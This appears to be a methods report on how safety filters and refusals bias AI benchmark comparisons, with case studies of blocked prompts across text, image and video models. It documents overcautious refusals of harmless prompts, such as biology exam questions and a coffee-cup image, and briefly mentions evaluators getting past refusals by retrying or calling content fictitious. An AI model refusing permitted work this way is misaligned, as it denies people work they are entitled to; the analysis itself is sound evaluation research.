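In a comparison of more than two models, the simplest way to drop blocked prompts is to remove a prompt from the whole comparison if any model's filter blocks it. The losses grow quickly as more models are added. If each of ten models independently blocks 5% of the prompts, all ten answer only about 60% of them (0.95^10).

Filters probably overlap, because companies try to stop some of the same things. The overlap makes a large difference to the number of prompts left, as this table shows for ten models that each block 50 prompts out of 1,000:

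| Overlap between the ten filters | Prompts kept |
|---|---|
| All block the same 50 prompts | 950 |
| Each blocks a random half of the same 100 sensitive prompts | about 900 |
| Each blocks a random quarter of the same 200 sensitive prompts | about 811 |
| Each blocks 50 prompts at random from all 1,000 | about 599 |
| No two filters block the same prompt | 500 |

A larger set of kept prompts can be more biased than a smaller one. When all ten filters' refusals fall within the same 100 sensitive prompts, about 900 prompts remain, almost none of them sensitive. If one model is unusually good at sensitive prompts, its advantage disappears from the results. When refusals fall at random across all 1,000 prompts, the evaluator loses 400, but the remaining 600 are representative.

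One strict model can account for nearly all the dropped prompts. The second dataset that Kashif and colleagues tested asked models what action to take in situations such as a request for housing assistance. Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. These were trained refusals, but they reduce the number of usable prompts in the same way as filter blocks. Keeping only the prompts that all three models answered would have left 2 of the 60 about North Koreans and 27 of the 60 about Americans, so Llama 3.1's refusals would have almost entirely determined what the evaluator could learn about the other two models.

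A small share of missing outputs can also remove a larger share of the tasks. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compared repetitive writing in 18 language models, giving each model 112 tasks up to ten times. Only 1.15% of the expected outputs were missing, because of filters or for other reasons. All of the missing outputs came from three models, and they were concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, had no outputs for six of the 27 workplace-chat tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 was missing 140 outputs, which affected at least 14 tasks because each task had at most ten outputs per model. Requiring complete data from every model therefore removes at least an eighth of the benchmark.

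Roongta and colleagues rescored the models using only the tasks that all 18 had completed. The top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same, but seven models in the middle changed position. These changes are weak evidence of bias because each model stayed within the range of ranks that the choice of tasks already made plausible. They still show that a gap of about 1% can rearrange closely matched models.

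A system's filter can change comparisons between other systems. Suppose A and B answer every prompt in the 1,000-prompt example, but the evaluator adds a model C whose filter blocks all 200 people prompts. Dropping those prompts for every model lowers A's win rate against B from 51.0% to 45.0%.

Benchmarks that use a panel of models to remove easy questions have a related problem, which Li measured with stored results from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The panel keeps only the questions that fewer than half its members solve. Each member therefore helps to remove questions it answers correctly, which lowers its score on those that remain. The average loss was 4.07 points on a panel of eight models but only 0.39 points on a panel of 96, because each member has less influence on a larger panel. By contrast, when a prompt is dropped if any system refuses it, adding more systems increases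 the number of dropped prompts.

### Cycles and Elo ratings

Evaluators can keep many of these prompts by dropping a prompt from the comparison between two models only if a filter blocked one of those two. With ten models that each block 5% of prompts independently, every pair keeps about 90% of the prompts instead of 60%. However, raters then judge different pairs on different prompts, so the results may contradict one another.

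Take 60 ordinary prompts and 40 that ask for pictures of people, and suppose that C's filter blocks all 40 people prompts.

| Pair | Ordinary prompts | People prompts | Result after pair-by-pair dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 40% | A wins 80% | A wins 56% of 100 |
| B against C | B wins 55% | C is blocked | B wins 55% of 60 |
| C against A | C wins 55% | C is blocked | C wins 55% of 60 |

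Overall, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. On the ordinary prompts alone, B beats both A and C, and C beats A, so there is no cycle. The cycle appears because A's overall win against B comes from the people prompts, on which C is never compared.

A cycle can have other causes. In a December 2024 update to *Imagen 3*, raters who judged visual quality preferred Midjourney v6 to Ideogram V2 in 50.4% of comparisons, Ideogram V2 to Recraft V3 in 50.9%, and Recraft V3 to Midjourney v6 in 57.6%. The first two margins are so small that chance could easily explain the cycle. Raters may also value different qualities when comparing different pairs.

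An Elo rating gives each model one number, so it cannot represent a cycle. Under the usual formula, a 56% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 42 points and a 55% win rate to about 35. A should therefore be 42 points above B, B 35 above C, and C 35 above A, which would put A 112 points above itself.

A program that fits the ratings has to find a compromise. If each pair of models receives the same number of ratings and the average is set at 1,000, the results are roughly as follows:

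| Model | Elo after pair-by-pair dropping | Elo on the 60 prompts all three answered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,002 | 965 |
| B | 998 | 1,035 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The order is reversed. Pair-by-pair dropping also shrinks the gap between first and last from 70 points to about 5, because the contradictory results largely cancel out. An evaluator would probably report a three-way tie. Roongta and colleagues calculate that 18,000 balanced comparisons among their 18 models would still leave a standard error of about 8 Elo points per model, which is larger than this gap.

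The compromise also depends on how the evaluator distributes the ratings. If raters judge every available prompt once, they compare A with B 100 times, but each of these models with C only 60 times. The comparison between A and B then has more influence, and A's lead over B grows to about 16 points.

Some leaderboards calculate Elo sequentially, updating the ratings after every comparison. Roongta and colleagues used this method for public votes, with the winner of an even match gaining 16 points and the loser dropping 16. A single vote would therefore outweigh the 5-point gap between A and B, and the final order would depend largely on which comparisons came last. More votes would not fix this, since in their simulations of 18 equally good models, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings stayed at about 170 points even with 30 times as many votes.

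They recommend fitting all the votes at once with a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each system a fixed strength and predicts each result from the difference between the two systems' strengths. This removes the effect of the order in which votes arrive, and the estimates become more precise as votes accumulate. But the model cannot resolve the cycle, because it still assumes that one number per system explains every comparison, whichever prompts the raters used.

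The correct ranking for unfiltered quality depends on how C would have done on the 40 people prompts. If C had lost to A on two-thirds of them and beaten B on two-thirds, the full order would be A, C, B. If C had lost all 40 to both A and B, the order would be A, B, C, and if it had won all 40, C would come first. A beats B on the full set in every case, so a ranking based only on the prompts that all three models answered puts A and B in the wrong order.

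## Which prompts are blocked

Published tests show that safety filters block some subjects almost completely and allow others. The pattern changes with the system, the software that sends the prompts and the date. Because the blocking isn't random, dropping blocked prompts can bias a comparison as well as make it less precise.

### Subjects and tasks in text benchmarks

The clearest evidence comes from a small test in June 2026. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Claude Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, with 15 questions from each of eight subjects. Each question had its own session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and came with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, received the same questions in the same way as a control.

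| Subject | Reason for including it | Blocked for Fable 5, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | No plausible safety concern | 0 |
| Philosophy | No plausible safety concern | 0 |
| Econometrics | No plausible safety concern | 0 |
| High-school biology | Ordinary coursework near a sensitive field | 15 |
| College chemistry | Ordinary coursework near a sensitive field | 9 |
| College medicine | Ordinary coursework near a sensitive field | 8 |
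| Virology | Likely target of the filter | 11 |
| Computer security | Likely target of the filter | 0 |

The filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so the testing software doesn't explain the missing answers. If the blocks had been random, the chance that any four subjects would have no blocked questions would be less than one in a quadrillion. Many of the blocked questions were harmless. One was about natural selection among giraffes, and another was about how long the body takes to rebuild phosphocreatine, a muscle fuel, after very hard exercise.

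Fifteen questions per subject are too few for finer distinctions. If the filter were equally strict on biology and virology, a gap as large as 15 blocks against 11 would appear about one time in ten. A subject with no blocks in 15 questions could have a true block rate of up to about 20%. The probe also used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random selection, and it tested the filter at a single point in time.

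Even so, dropping the blocked questions would clearly change what the test covers. Biology, chemistry, medicine and virology account for half of the 120 questions but only 17 of the 77 that remain, and none of those 17 are from high-school biology.

The absence of blocks in computer security is surprising because Vals AI, a company that tests models, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The MMLU questions test knowledge of security concepts, so the filter may react mainly to practical work such as writing or running code. The share of questions it removes evidently varies widely between benchmarks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* says the refusals mainly affected four of the company's benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.1, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, and three collections of academic questions.

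Blocks also vary by task within a subject. For *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, the biology software company LatchBio made 10,552 runs of the newer Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks in September 2026. Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on pathogens, such as studying how microbes come to resist drugs. It also refused some less obviously risky work, such as assessing how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. But it never refused a task about zebrafish, mice or other model organisms. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks.

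Most refusals on LatchBio's biosecurity benchmarks came almost instantly, which suggests an input filter. On the other benchmarks, most came partway through the analysis, typically after the model had run four commands. A block at that stage may depend on how the model approaches the task as well as on the task itself, so the data could be missing not at random.

Creative prompts can set off these filters too. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested how well models design interactive stories, in which the audience influences the plot. Fable 5's filter blocked four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content" and blocked them again on several further attempts. Two of the blocked prompts were among the benchmark's four puzzle prompts, so dropping them would halve that part of the test. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental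 hospital.

The grader in this benchmark, another Claude model called Sonnet 5, refused to give two of the ratings for a puzzle by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. A refusal by the grader can leave a gap in the scores of another company's model. Koenitz and colleagues filled this gap with ratings from an older grader. They got past other refusals by retrying or by adding that the content was fictitious.

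### Images and video

Image systems have blocked pictures of people especially often. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) requested images of 300 cultural subjects from 64 countries, 50 in each of six categories. DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, produced only 33.5% of the requested images in the "People" category, which covered politicians, musicians, athletes and other public figures. In the other categories it produced between 78.5% (art) and 97.6% (food and fashion). Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022, produced more than 95% in every category.

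DALL-E 3 refused 17% of requests overall. Images of people made up a sixth of the requests but about two-thirds of the refusals, so the overall rate shows little about which images were missing. Stable Diffusion 1.5's filter instead blocked art at the highest rate, and the model produced nearly 99% of the requested images of people.

Both systems are now old, but newer ones also differ widely. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, wrote neutral descriptions of 1,831 scenes that tend to evoke stereotypes and requested three images of each. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2's rate was 44.0% for prompts about race, 29.9% for religion and 19.0% for professions. One prompt that failed all three times was "A bartender being described after taking a customer's order."

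Dai and colleagues think prompts are blocked when they combine a word for a group of people with a request to describe that group. They also saw Nano Banana 2 reply with text instead of an image when they used its chat interface, so some of the missing images may be due to the model itself and not a separate filter. In either case, they point out, Nano Banana 2's average score covers a different set of prompts from the other models' averages.

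Evaluators sometimes have to guess which missing images a filter blocked. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) found that the original Nano Banana had no error code for filtered content. The evaluators counted its "UNKNOWN" errors as blocks, because these appeared on prompts that other systems had refused for safety reasons.

Filters can also reject images the evaluator supplies. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) asked models to predict the emotions pictures arouse in viewers. GPT-4.1 blocked only sexually explicit pictures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked corpses, severe injuries and predators eating their prey. The blocked pictures presumably arouse some of the strongest reactions, so removing them leaves out one end of the scale under study.

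Block rates for video vary at least as widely. In *ICAT* (2026), which tests whether video models can predict physical accidents, OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 42.0% of requests and Google's Veo 3.1 refused 2.1%. These rates are per request rather than per prompt, and the evaluators retried refused prompts, sometimes with neutral rewording, until each system had returned 7,272 videos. A few repeatedly refused prompts could therefore account for many of Sora 2's 5,266 refusals.

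On less sensitive material, blocks can be very rare. *RoboTrustBench* (2026), which gives video models instructions for a robot arm, lost only three Veo 3.1 Fast videos to blocks. The example it shows came with a message about "third-party content". Refusals were similarly rare in *AtelierEval*, where a separate safety check had found nothing unsafe. A low block rate on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

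### Interfaces and conversations

The software an evaluator uses can also greatly change the block rate. LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 in two harnesses, programs that pass tasks to a model and carry out its commands. On SpatialBench-Verified, one of LatchBio's biology benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. It refused more often in Pi on every benchmark. Opus 5, however, refused more often in Claude Code on every benchmark outside biosecurity, so evaluators cannot assume that one harness is stricter and adjust for it.

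Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (*Dual Standards*, 2026) looked for a similar difference between companies' APIs and their public websites. In October 2025 they sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both routes. Two people, working together, and two language models then judged which reply in each pair was more "moderated". The term covered warnings and evasive answers as well as refusals, so the results don't show how often prompts were blocked.

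| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently stricter than the APIs. All the judges' results were in that direction, but the differences found by the human judges and GPT-4o are small enough to be due to chance. The differences were much larger with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, but its verdicts on ChatGPT's replies matched the human ones only 14% of the time. A separate classifier, which labelled each reply on its own, found the website stricter for ChatGPT but the API stricter for Gemini. The study had no harmless statements for comparison, so it is unclear whether any difference would affect an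 ordinary benchmark.

Earlier messages in a conversation can matter more than the prompt itself. *The Violation State* (2026) tested a chatbot with harmless image requests. The chatbot refused none of the 40 requests sent in fresh conversations, but 116 of the 120 sent in conversations where an earlier request had broken the content rules. After a violation, it refused to draw a coffee cup in all 30 sessions, although it still wrote computer code. An evaluator who sends a whole benchmark in one conversation could therefore lose a long run of harmless prompts after a single violation, and which prompts were lost would depend on their order.

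Wording also matters, since a filter may block a puzzle in one format but not another, or a question in only one of two languages.

### Changes over time

Companies can change a filter without changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release the model for other uses while it refined the filter. An update on 7 August 2026 reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic expected the update to block far fewer everyday health and educational questions, but continued to block requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

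The June result for high-school biology is therefore probably out of date. If the 85% reduction applied equally to all 43 blocked MMLU questions, about six would still be blocked. But 11 of the 43 were in virology, which is still restricted, so the true number could be higher.

If an evaluator had compared Fable 5 with a rival in June and dropped the blocked questions, the comparison would have included very little biology. Repeating it after the update would bring back many biology questions, and the win rate could shift even though neither model had changed. Readers might easily mistake the new win rate for progress by one of the companies.

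Blocks were still common after the update. At the start of September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported frequent refusals on biology and cybersecurity tasks, and fallback models helped with 23 of the 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1. That month, Anthropic listed biology among the categories where its filters had the lowest false positive rates. This is compatible with LatchBio's results, because Anthropic intends to block much professional biology research and would not count those refusals as false positives.

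### Performance on the blocked prompts

There is strong evidence that blocked prompts cluster by content. Dropping them biases the win rate only if one model would have won more often on them than on the rest, and evaluators have rarely measured whether this is the case.

The June probe reported whether each model answered, but not whether its answers were correct. Reporting just Opus 4.8's accuracy on the 43 blocked questions would have shown whether they were unusually hard for a related model. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 reasoned better than Opus 5 on several tasks, but called an overall comparison "quite difficult" because the models had attempted problems of different difficulty.

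Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, offers rare evidence on whether blocked tasks are harder than others. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself. Its filter diverted others to Opus 4.8 partway through, and the pass rate on those was 17.6%. The lower rate could reflect harder tasks or the weaker model. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the undiverted tasks and 24.0% when the diverted ones were included, so the diverted tasks were probably about as hard for it as the rest. How Fable 5 would have done on them without the filter is unknown.

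Dropping prompts may hurt Fable 5's results. Anthropic restricts biology prompts because the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and a filter aimed at a model's most dangerous strengths could remove prompts on which it would beat other models. This is less likely for high-school biology, where most leading models would probably answer nearly every question correctly.

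## Published comparisons that removed blocked prompts

A December 2023 study of Google's Gemini Pro gives some evidence of how a model would have done on the prompts its filter blocked, and shows how much dropping those prompts can change a ranking.

### Gemini Pro's missing translations

In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared Gemini Pro with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on ten datasets. The models are long out of date, but few later studies lost so much data to blocking and reported it in such detail. In one test, each model translated the same 1,012 English sentences into 20 languages. The score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a human one.

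Gemini Pro often returned a "Blocked Response" error instead of a translation. In the revised version of the study, dated 27 December, it did so for more than half the sentences in 12 of the 20 languages, including Tamil, Georgian, Irish and Hausa. It scored 4.6 in Tok Pisin and below 1 in the other eleven. Gemini returned translations for most of the same English sentences when the target language was French or Ukrainian, so their content cannot have been the only trigger.

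The revised study gives results with and without the languages in which Gemini blocked more than 50% of responses. It also adds Mixtral, an openly available model, to the translation test. The scores for prompts without worked examples average out as follows:

| Model | All 20 languages | The 8 languages kept | The 12 languages dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.1 | 50.3 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.1 | 51.6 | 30.7 |
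| Mixtral | 27.0 | 36.3 | 20.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 20.6 | 50.6 | 0.5 |

Dropping the 12 languages moves Gemini Pro from last place to second and GPT-4 Turbo from first to third. The top three are so close on the remaining languages that a single one, Magahi, decides their order. GPT-4 Turbo did unusually badly in Magahi, a language of northern India, scoring 26.4 against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 39.2. If Magahi were dropped too, Gemini Pro would lead with 54.2, followed by GPT-4 Turbo with 53.7 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 53.4.

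Removing the languages that Gemini blocked also reversed the order of the two OpenAI models. GPT-4 Turbo led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 7.0 points on all 20 languages but trailed by 1.4 on the eight that remained, because it led by an average of 12.7 points on the 12 that were removed. The eight-language average would mislead someone choosing between the two OpenAI models, even though Gemini was not one of the options.

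Neither average measures how well Gemini translates without its filter. The 20-language average counts a blocked translation as almost worthless, which is the right scoring for a customer who needs Tamil. The eight-language average covers only the languages in which Gemini usually answered.

The first version of the study, dated 19 December, comes closer to showing how Gemini would have performed without the blocks. Akter and colleagues tested each sentence with no worked examples and again with five, and classed it as blocked if either attempt returned the error. On the unblocked sentences, Gemini beat GPT-4 Turbo by 2.6 points without examples and 1.6 with them. It beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 2.0 points without examples and 2.7 with them.

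The blocked sentences were harder to translate. Both OpenAI models typically did worse on them, and so did Gemini when it blocked a sentence in only one format. The sentences blocked in one format are rare direct evidence, because they show how Gemini itself translated material it sometimes blocked. They suggest that dropping blocked sentences made Gemini look better by removing ones it would have translated poorly. Sentences that Gemini blocked in both formats might have been even harder, or might have differed in some other way.

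Based on the pattern of scores, Akter and colleagues thought that Gemini blocked responses when its confidence was low, but they could not observe why it withheld a response. If they were right, the translations were missing not at random, and the blocks may have had little to do with safety.

The two versions also report different translation scores for Gemini. Its average without worked examples fell from 29.6 to 20.6, while GPT-4 Turbo's barely moved (46.6 to 46.1) and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose slightly (37.5 to 39.1). In Waray, a language of the Philippines, Gemini went from 59.1, the best score of the three, to 0.4. In Hausa it went from 37.3 to almost zero. The model's ability is unlikely to have changed that much in eight days. A change in the filter, in the evaluators' access or in the scoring of blocked responses seems a more likely explanation. Akter and colleagues say they had disabled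 Gemini's safety settings, so turning off the adjustable filters was evidently not enough to prevent blocks.

Excluding whole languages based on a threshold is also crude. If Gemini blocked 51% of a language's 1,012 sentences, the rule discarded all of them, including almost 500 that Gemini had translated. If it blocked 49%, the language stayed in and the blocked sentences lowered Gemini's average. This may have happened in Magahi, where Gemini's score fell from 40.4 to 24.8 between versions. Dropping individual sentences, as in the first version, avoids both problems.

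In the other tests, Akter and colleagues counted blocked responses as wrong. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Gemini responded to more than 95% of questions in most subjects, but to only 85% on moral scenarios and 28% on human sexuality. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, it blocked 68.4% of the questions about formal fallacies, which ask whether an argument is logically valid. If Gemini had answered all of these blocked questions correctly, its overall score would have risen by about 2.5 points, less than half of the 5.4 points by which it trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Blocking accounts for far more of Gemini's poor results in translation.

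### Missing sentiment ratings

Some tests have no sensible score for a blocked prompt. In *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis*, Buscemi and Proverbio (2024) asked four models to rate the happiness of a text's writer from 1 to 10. They used 20 short texts in ten languages and ran each one several times. Gemini Pro's filter blocked some of the texts. Counting each block as a zero would have lowered Gemini's average even though it had given no rating, so they left the blocked ratings out of their averages.

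This comparison dropped blocked prompts separately for each model, so ChatGPT's averages covered all the texts and languages, while Gemini's covered only what its filter allowed. The filter almost always blocked a text that praised a restaurant's cooking and then mentioned a shooting by a waiter, and the few remaining ratings gave a very wide confidence interval. Gemini blocked another text, a sarcastic remark about eating where the neighbourhood bullies hang out, in all ten Japanese runs, no Chinese runs, and some but not all runs in each of the other eight languages. Overall, it blocked Spanish most often and French least often.

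Buscemi and Proverbio found that Gemini rated the same texts somewhat more negatively than ChatGPT did, and more negatively than the 62 volunteers did. Part of that difference could come from the mix of languages. Gemini's ratings tended to be high in German and Chinese and low in Polish and Russian, so its average for a text depends on which languages the filter let through.

The comparison between languages is partly protected against bias from blocked texts. For each text, Buscemi and Proverbio divided a language's rating by the average across all languages, then averaged these ratios over the texts. A language's score therefore does not rise merely because the filter blocked a low-rated text. But the average for each text includes only the ratings that survived the filter. Suppose there were only two languages, and a text would get 2 in Chinese and 4 in Japanese. The average is 3, so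 Chinese gets a ratio of 0.67. If the filter blocks the Japanese version, the average is 2 and Chinese gets a ratio of 1, which hides its lower rating.

Google allowed users to turn these filters off, but Buscemi and Proverbio kept the default setting to test the models as most people would use them. Their averages don't quite reflect that use because they exclude the blocked prompts, for which a user would have received an error. The averages also don't describe the model without its filter. A separate analysis of the blocks by language and by text shows where the ratings are missing.

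### Prompts removed before the test

Evaluators can also remove prompts while building the test. The final results then have no gaps, so checking each model's coverage won't reveal the removal.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, built a dataset of 798,090 human choices between pairs of images, trained an automatic grader on those choices, and used it to rank 20 image models. Many of the prompts came from DiffusionDB, a large collection of prompts users had written for an image generator. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite these as plain sentences, which also made many of them tamer. They then used an automatic score to remove unsuitable prompts and ran the rest through the stricter safety checker of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image model at the time.

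DALL·E 2 was also one of the 20 models in the ranking. The dataset contains 101,869 of its images, the same number as from each of two versions of Stable Diffusion, so it appears to have refused none of the remaining prompts. Prompt cleaning had already removed the prompts it would have refused. The account of the cleaning does not include their number, so readers cannot calculate even an upper limit on the bias this removal could have caused.

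The direction of any bias is also unknown. If the prompts in the final benchmark went through the same checker, DALL·E 2 avoided the losses its filter would have caused, but it had no chance to win on the blocked subjects. On animation prompts, it scored 0.08 points above Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.14 below Stable Diffusion 2.0, so a small bias could change its rank.

DALL·E 2's filter may affect the grader for longer than it affects the ranking. The grader was trained on people's preferences among images whose subjects the filter allowed, but other researchers can use it to score any image. Wu and colleagues found that it predicted 83.3% of human choices on their test set. Since the test set also includes DALL·E 2's images for every prompt, that figure is weak evidence of the grader's accuracy on subjects the filter blocked.

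*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did the opposite, dropping prompts that too few models refused. The benchmark tests in Japanese whether models refuse requests that violate medical ethics. Five language models wrote 3,350 harmful questions based on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Five others, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, then tried to answer them. Liu and colleagues kept only the 1,935 questions that at least two of these five refused. They identified refusals by searching for Japanese phrases such as "I cannot answer", so these were mostly trained refusals, but the selection problem is the same as with filters.

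The rule is sensible in that a question several models refuse is more likely to be harmful. However, four or five models may answer a question either because it is harmless or because they share a weakness. A safety benchmark should discard the harmless questions and ideally keep those that expose a shared weakness. The rule removed 1,415 questions without distinguishing between the two.

The selection could also favour the five model families used to choose the questions, because the benchmark includes only questions that at least two of them had refused. Liu and colleagues checked for this by comparing 15 models from these families with Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2, which come from other families. Those three had an average safety score of 6.17 out of 10. Claude models averaged 8.81, GPT models 8.75, Qwen 6.27, Gemini 5.66 and DeepSeek 5.62.

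Liu and colleagues argue that if the selection had helped these families, all five should have beaten those outside the group. This is reasonable evidence against a large, uniform advantage. But the advantage could have been uneven, because if a family refused often, its refusals would have determined more of the questions. If Claude and GPT supplied most of the refusals, they would have gained the most. Their high scores could equally reflect better safety training, the explanation Liu and colleagues prefer.

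Their other checks are also inconclusive. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that both selected questions and took the final test, scored 9.06. Claude Opus 4.1, which did not select questions, scored 9.36, but the Claude family's average implies that the third Claude model, 3.5 Haiku, scored only about 8.0, so Sonnet 4 ranked between the two. A test across all 18 models found no significant difference between the five families and the three models outside them (p = 0.30), but a 95% interval calculated by resampling put the families' advantage between 0.03 and 2.11 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that three outside models are too few to rule out a bias, and suggest that people or unrelated models should choose the questions in future.

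Liu and colleagues removed data a second time after four models had turned the questions into longer conversations, using seven strategies for getting around a refusal. This step should have produced 54,180 conversations (1,935 × 7 × 4), but only about 50,000 remained after the failures were discarded. They grouped conversations that a model had refused to write with those lost to network problems. Separate counts would have been more useful, because only the network losses are likely to be unrelated to the content.

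### Image and video developers' comparisons

A company that compares its own image model with a rival's may obtain the two models' images in different ways. For *Imagen 3*, Google's team ran most outside models through their public services, but on two prompt sets it used DALL·E 3 images that OpenAI had already released, which a filter could no longer block. Of the three prompt sets used to measure overall preference, DALL·E 3 therefore faced a live filter only on GenAI-Bench, which has 1,600 prompts. Google also warned that products containing Imagen 3 might perform differently from the version it tested. Product filters could be one reason, although the warning does not mention them.

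Readers of such a comparison could not tell from the number of ratings whether the evaluators had dropped any prompts. On the smallest Imagen 3 set, of 170 prompts, each pair of models received about 2,500 ratings, or about 15 per prompt. If filters blocked 17 of the prompts and the evaluators spread the same number of ratings over the remaining 153, each prompt would receive about 16, and the confidence interval would look much the same.

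Readers therefore depend on an explicit statement of how blocked prompts were handled. The model cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3, Google's later image and video models, include no such rule, so a reader cannot tell whether a blocked prompt would count as a loss, be dropped from the comparison or be resubmitted to the model. A full statement can be very short. The comparison of English and Norwegian prompts described earlier needed only the number of responses blocked, the number removed and the rule for removing them.

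Sometimes a restriction removes a whole comparison. On its web page for Veo, Google leaves OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro out of the image-to-video tests, in which a model animates a picture, because Sora did not support realistic images of people. Readers can see the omission, and it avoids a win rate based on an unrepresentative set of pictures. But it also discards any evidence from pictures of landscapes, animals or objects, which Sora might have been able to animate. Google could have published a separate, labelled result for those pictures. A customer who mainly wants to animate family photographs, though, might reasonably treat the restriction as a decisive loss for Sora.

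On Chatbot Arena, visitors write prompts and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The site has offered an "exclude refusal" category alongside its overall ranking. The two rankings together are more informative than either alone, because a model that ranks higher once refusals are excluded was probably losing votes by declining to answer. But the category can't show how a model would have done on the prompts it refused, and a model that refuses its hardest prompts could rank higher in it as a result.

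### Safety tests

In a safety test, a refusal is often the right answer, so dropping blocked prompts can hide a filter's benefit. Suppose two systems use the same model, which would produce a dangerous image for 20 of 100 harmful prompts. System A has no filter. System B has a filter that blocks 50 of the prompts, including 10 of those 20. A delivers 20 dangerous images and B delivers 10. If the evaluator drops the blocked prompts, B's rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%, the same as A's.

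Lim, Han and colleagues (2025) excluded blocked prompts from the average safety scores published in *AssurAI*. They sent the 1,160 image prompts in their Korean safety dataset to Gemini 1.5 Flash up to three times each, and about 40% remained blocked. Another model rated the returned images on a scale from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe).

Those averages cover 625 images, with an overall mean of about 4.0. If each blocked prompt had counted as fully safe, the mean would have been about 4.4. Counting them all as safe is probably too generous, because the dataset also contains neutral prompts, and blocking one of those is a mistake. A 40% block rate should also have left about 696 images, roughly 70 more than the averages cover, and the difference is unexplained.

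Losses were heaviest among multiple-choice prompts, only three of which produced an image. Their average was 3.00, with a margin of error of 4.97 on a scale four points wide. Lim and colleagues interpret this as a sign of strict safety enforcement. They may well be right, but the evidence for it comes from the blocked prompts rather than the average. Anyone who read only the averages would conclude that multiple-choice prompts were the most dangerous kind.

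Lim and colleagues retried blocked image prompts. If the filter blocked a prompt twice and let it through on the third attempt, the average includes only the third result. But they tried each video prompt only once because of request limits, and Google's Veo 2.0 blocked 15.8% of them. The image and video block rates are therefore not directly comparable, although retries would normally reduce the image rate, which was already the higher of the two. Counting the blocked videos as fully safe would raise the video average only from about 3.9 to 4.0.

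Lee and colleagues kept refusals in the scores for the UniSAFE benchmark, where every prompt is meant to be risky. A refusal scores 0 for risk, a harmless answer 1, a moderately harmful answer 2 and a highly harmful one 3. Three language models score the answers. By their scores, the rate of harmful content in text-only tasks was 6.2% for GPT-5 and 36.4% for Gemini 2.5.

Much of GPT-5's advantage came from refusing prompts, which it did more often than Gemini on all seven kinds of task. Its average risk score in text-only tasks was 0.47. Since every answer scored at least 1, GPT-5 answered at most about 47% of those prompts. It therefore refused more than half, and those refusals make up most of its non-harmful results.

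If the harmful rates cover all prompts, the same scores can be used to calculate limits on the effect of dropping the refusals. GPT-5's rate in text-only tasks would rise from 6.2% to between 15% and 18%. Gemini's could not fall below 36.4%, so GPT-5 would still be clearly safer when it answered.

The result for generating images from text is much less certain. The harmful rates were 26.4% for GPT-5 and 44.0% for Gemini. After dropping refusals, at least 51% of GPT-5's images and at least 50% of Gemini's would be harmful, and the published scores set no useful upper limit for either. These limits are approximate because Lee and colleagues report harmful rates averaged over categories of harm. GPT-5's service delivered fewer harmful images, but its lead could come entirely from refusing more often.

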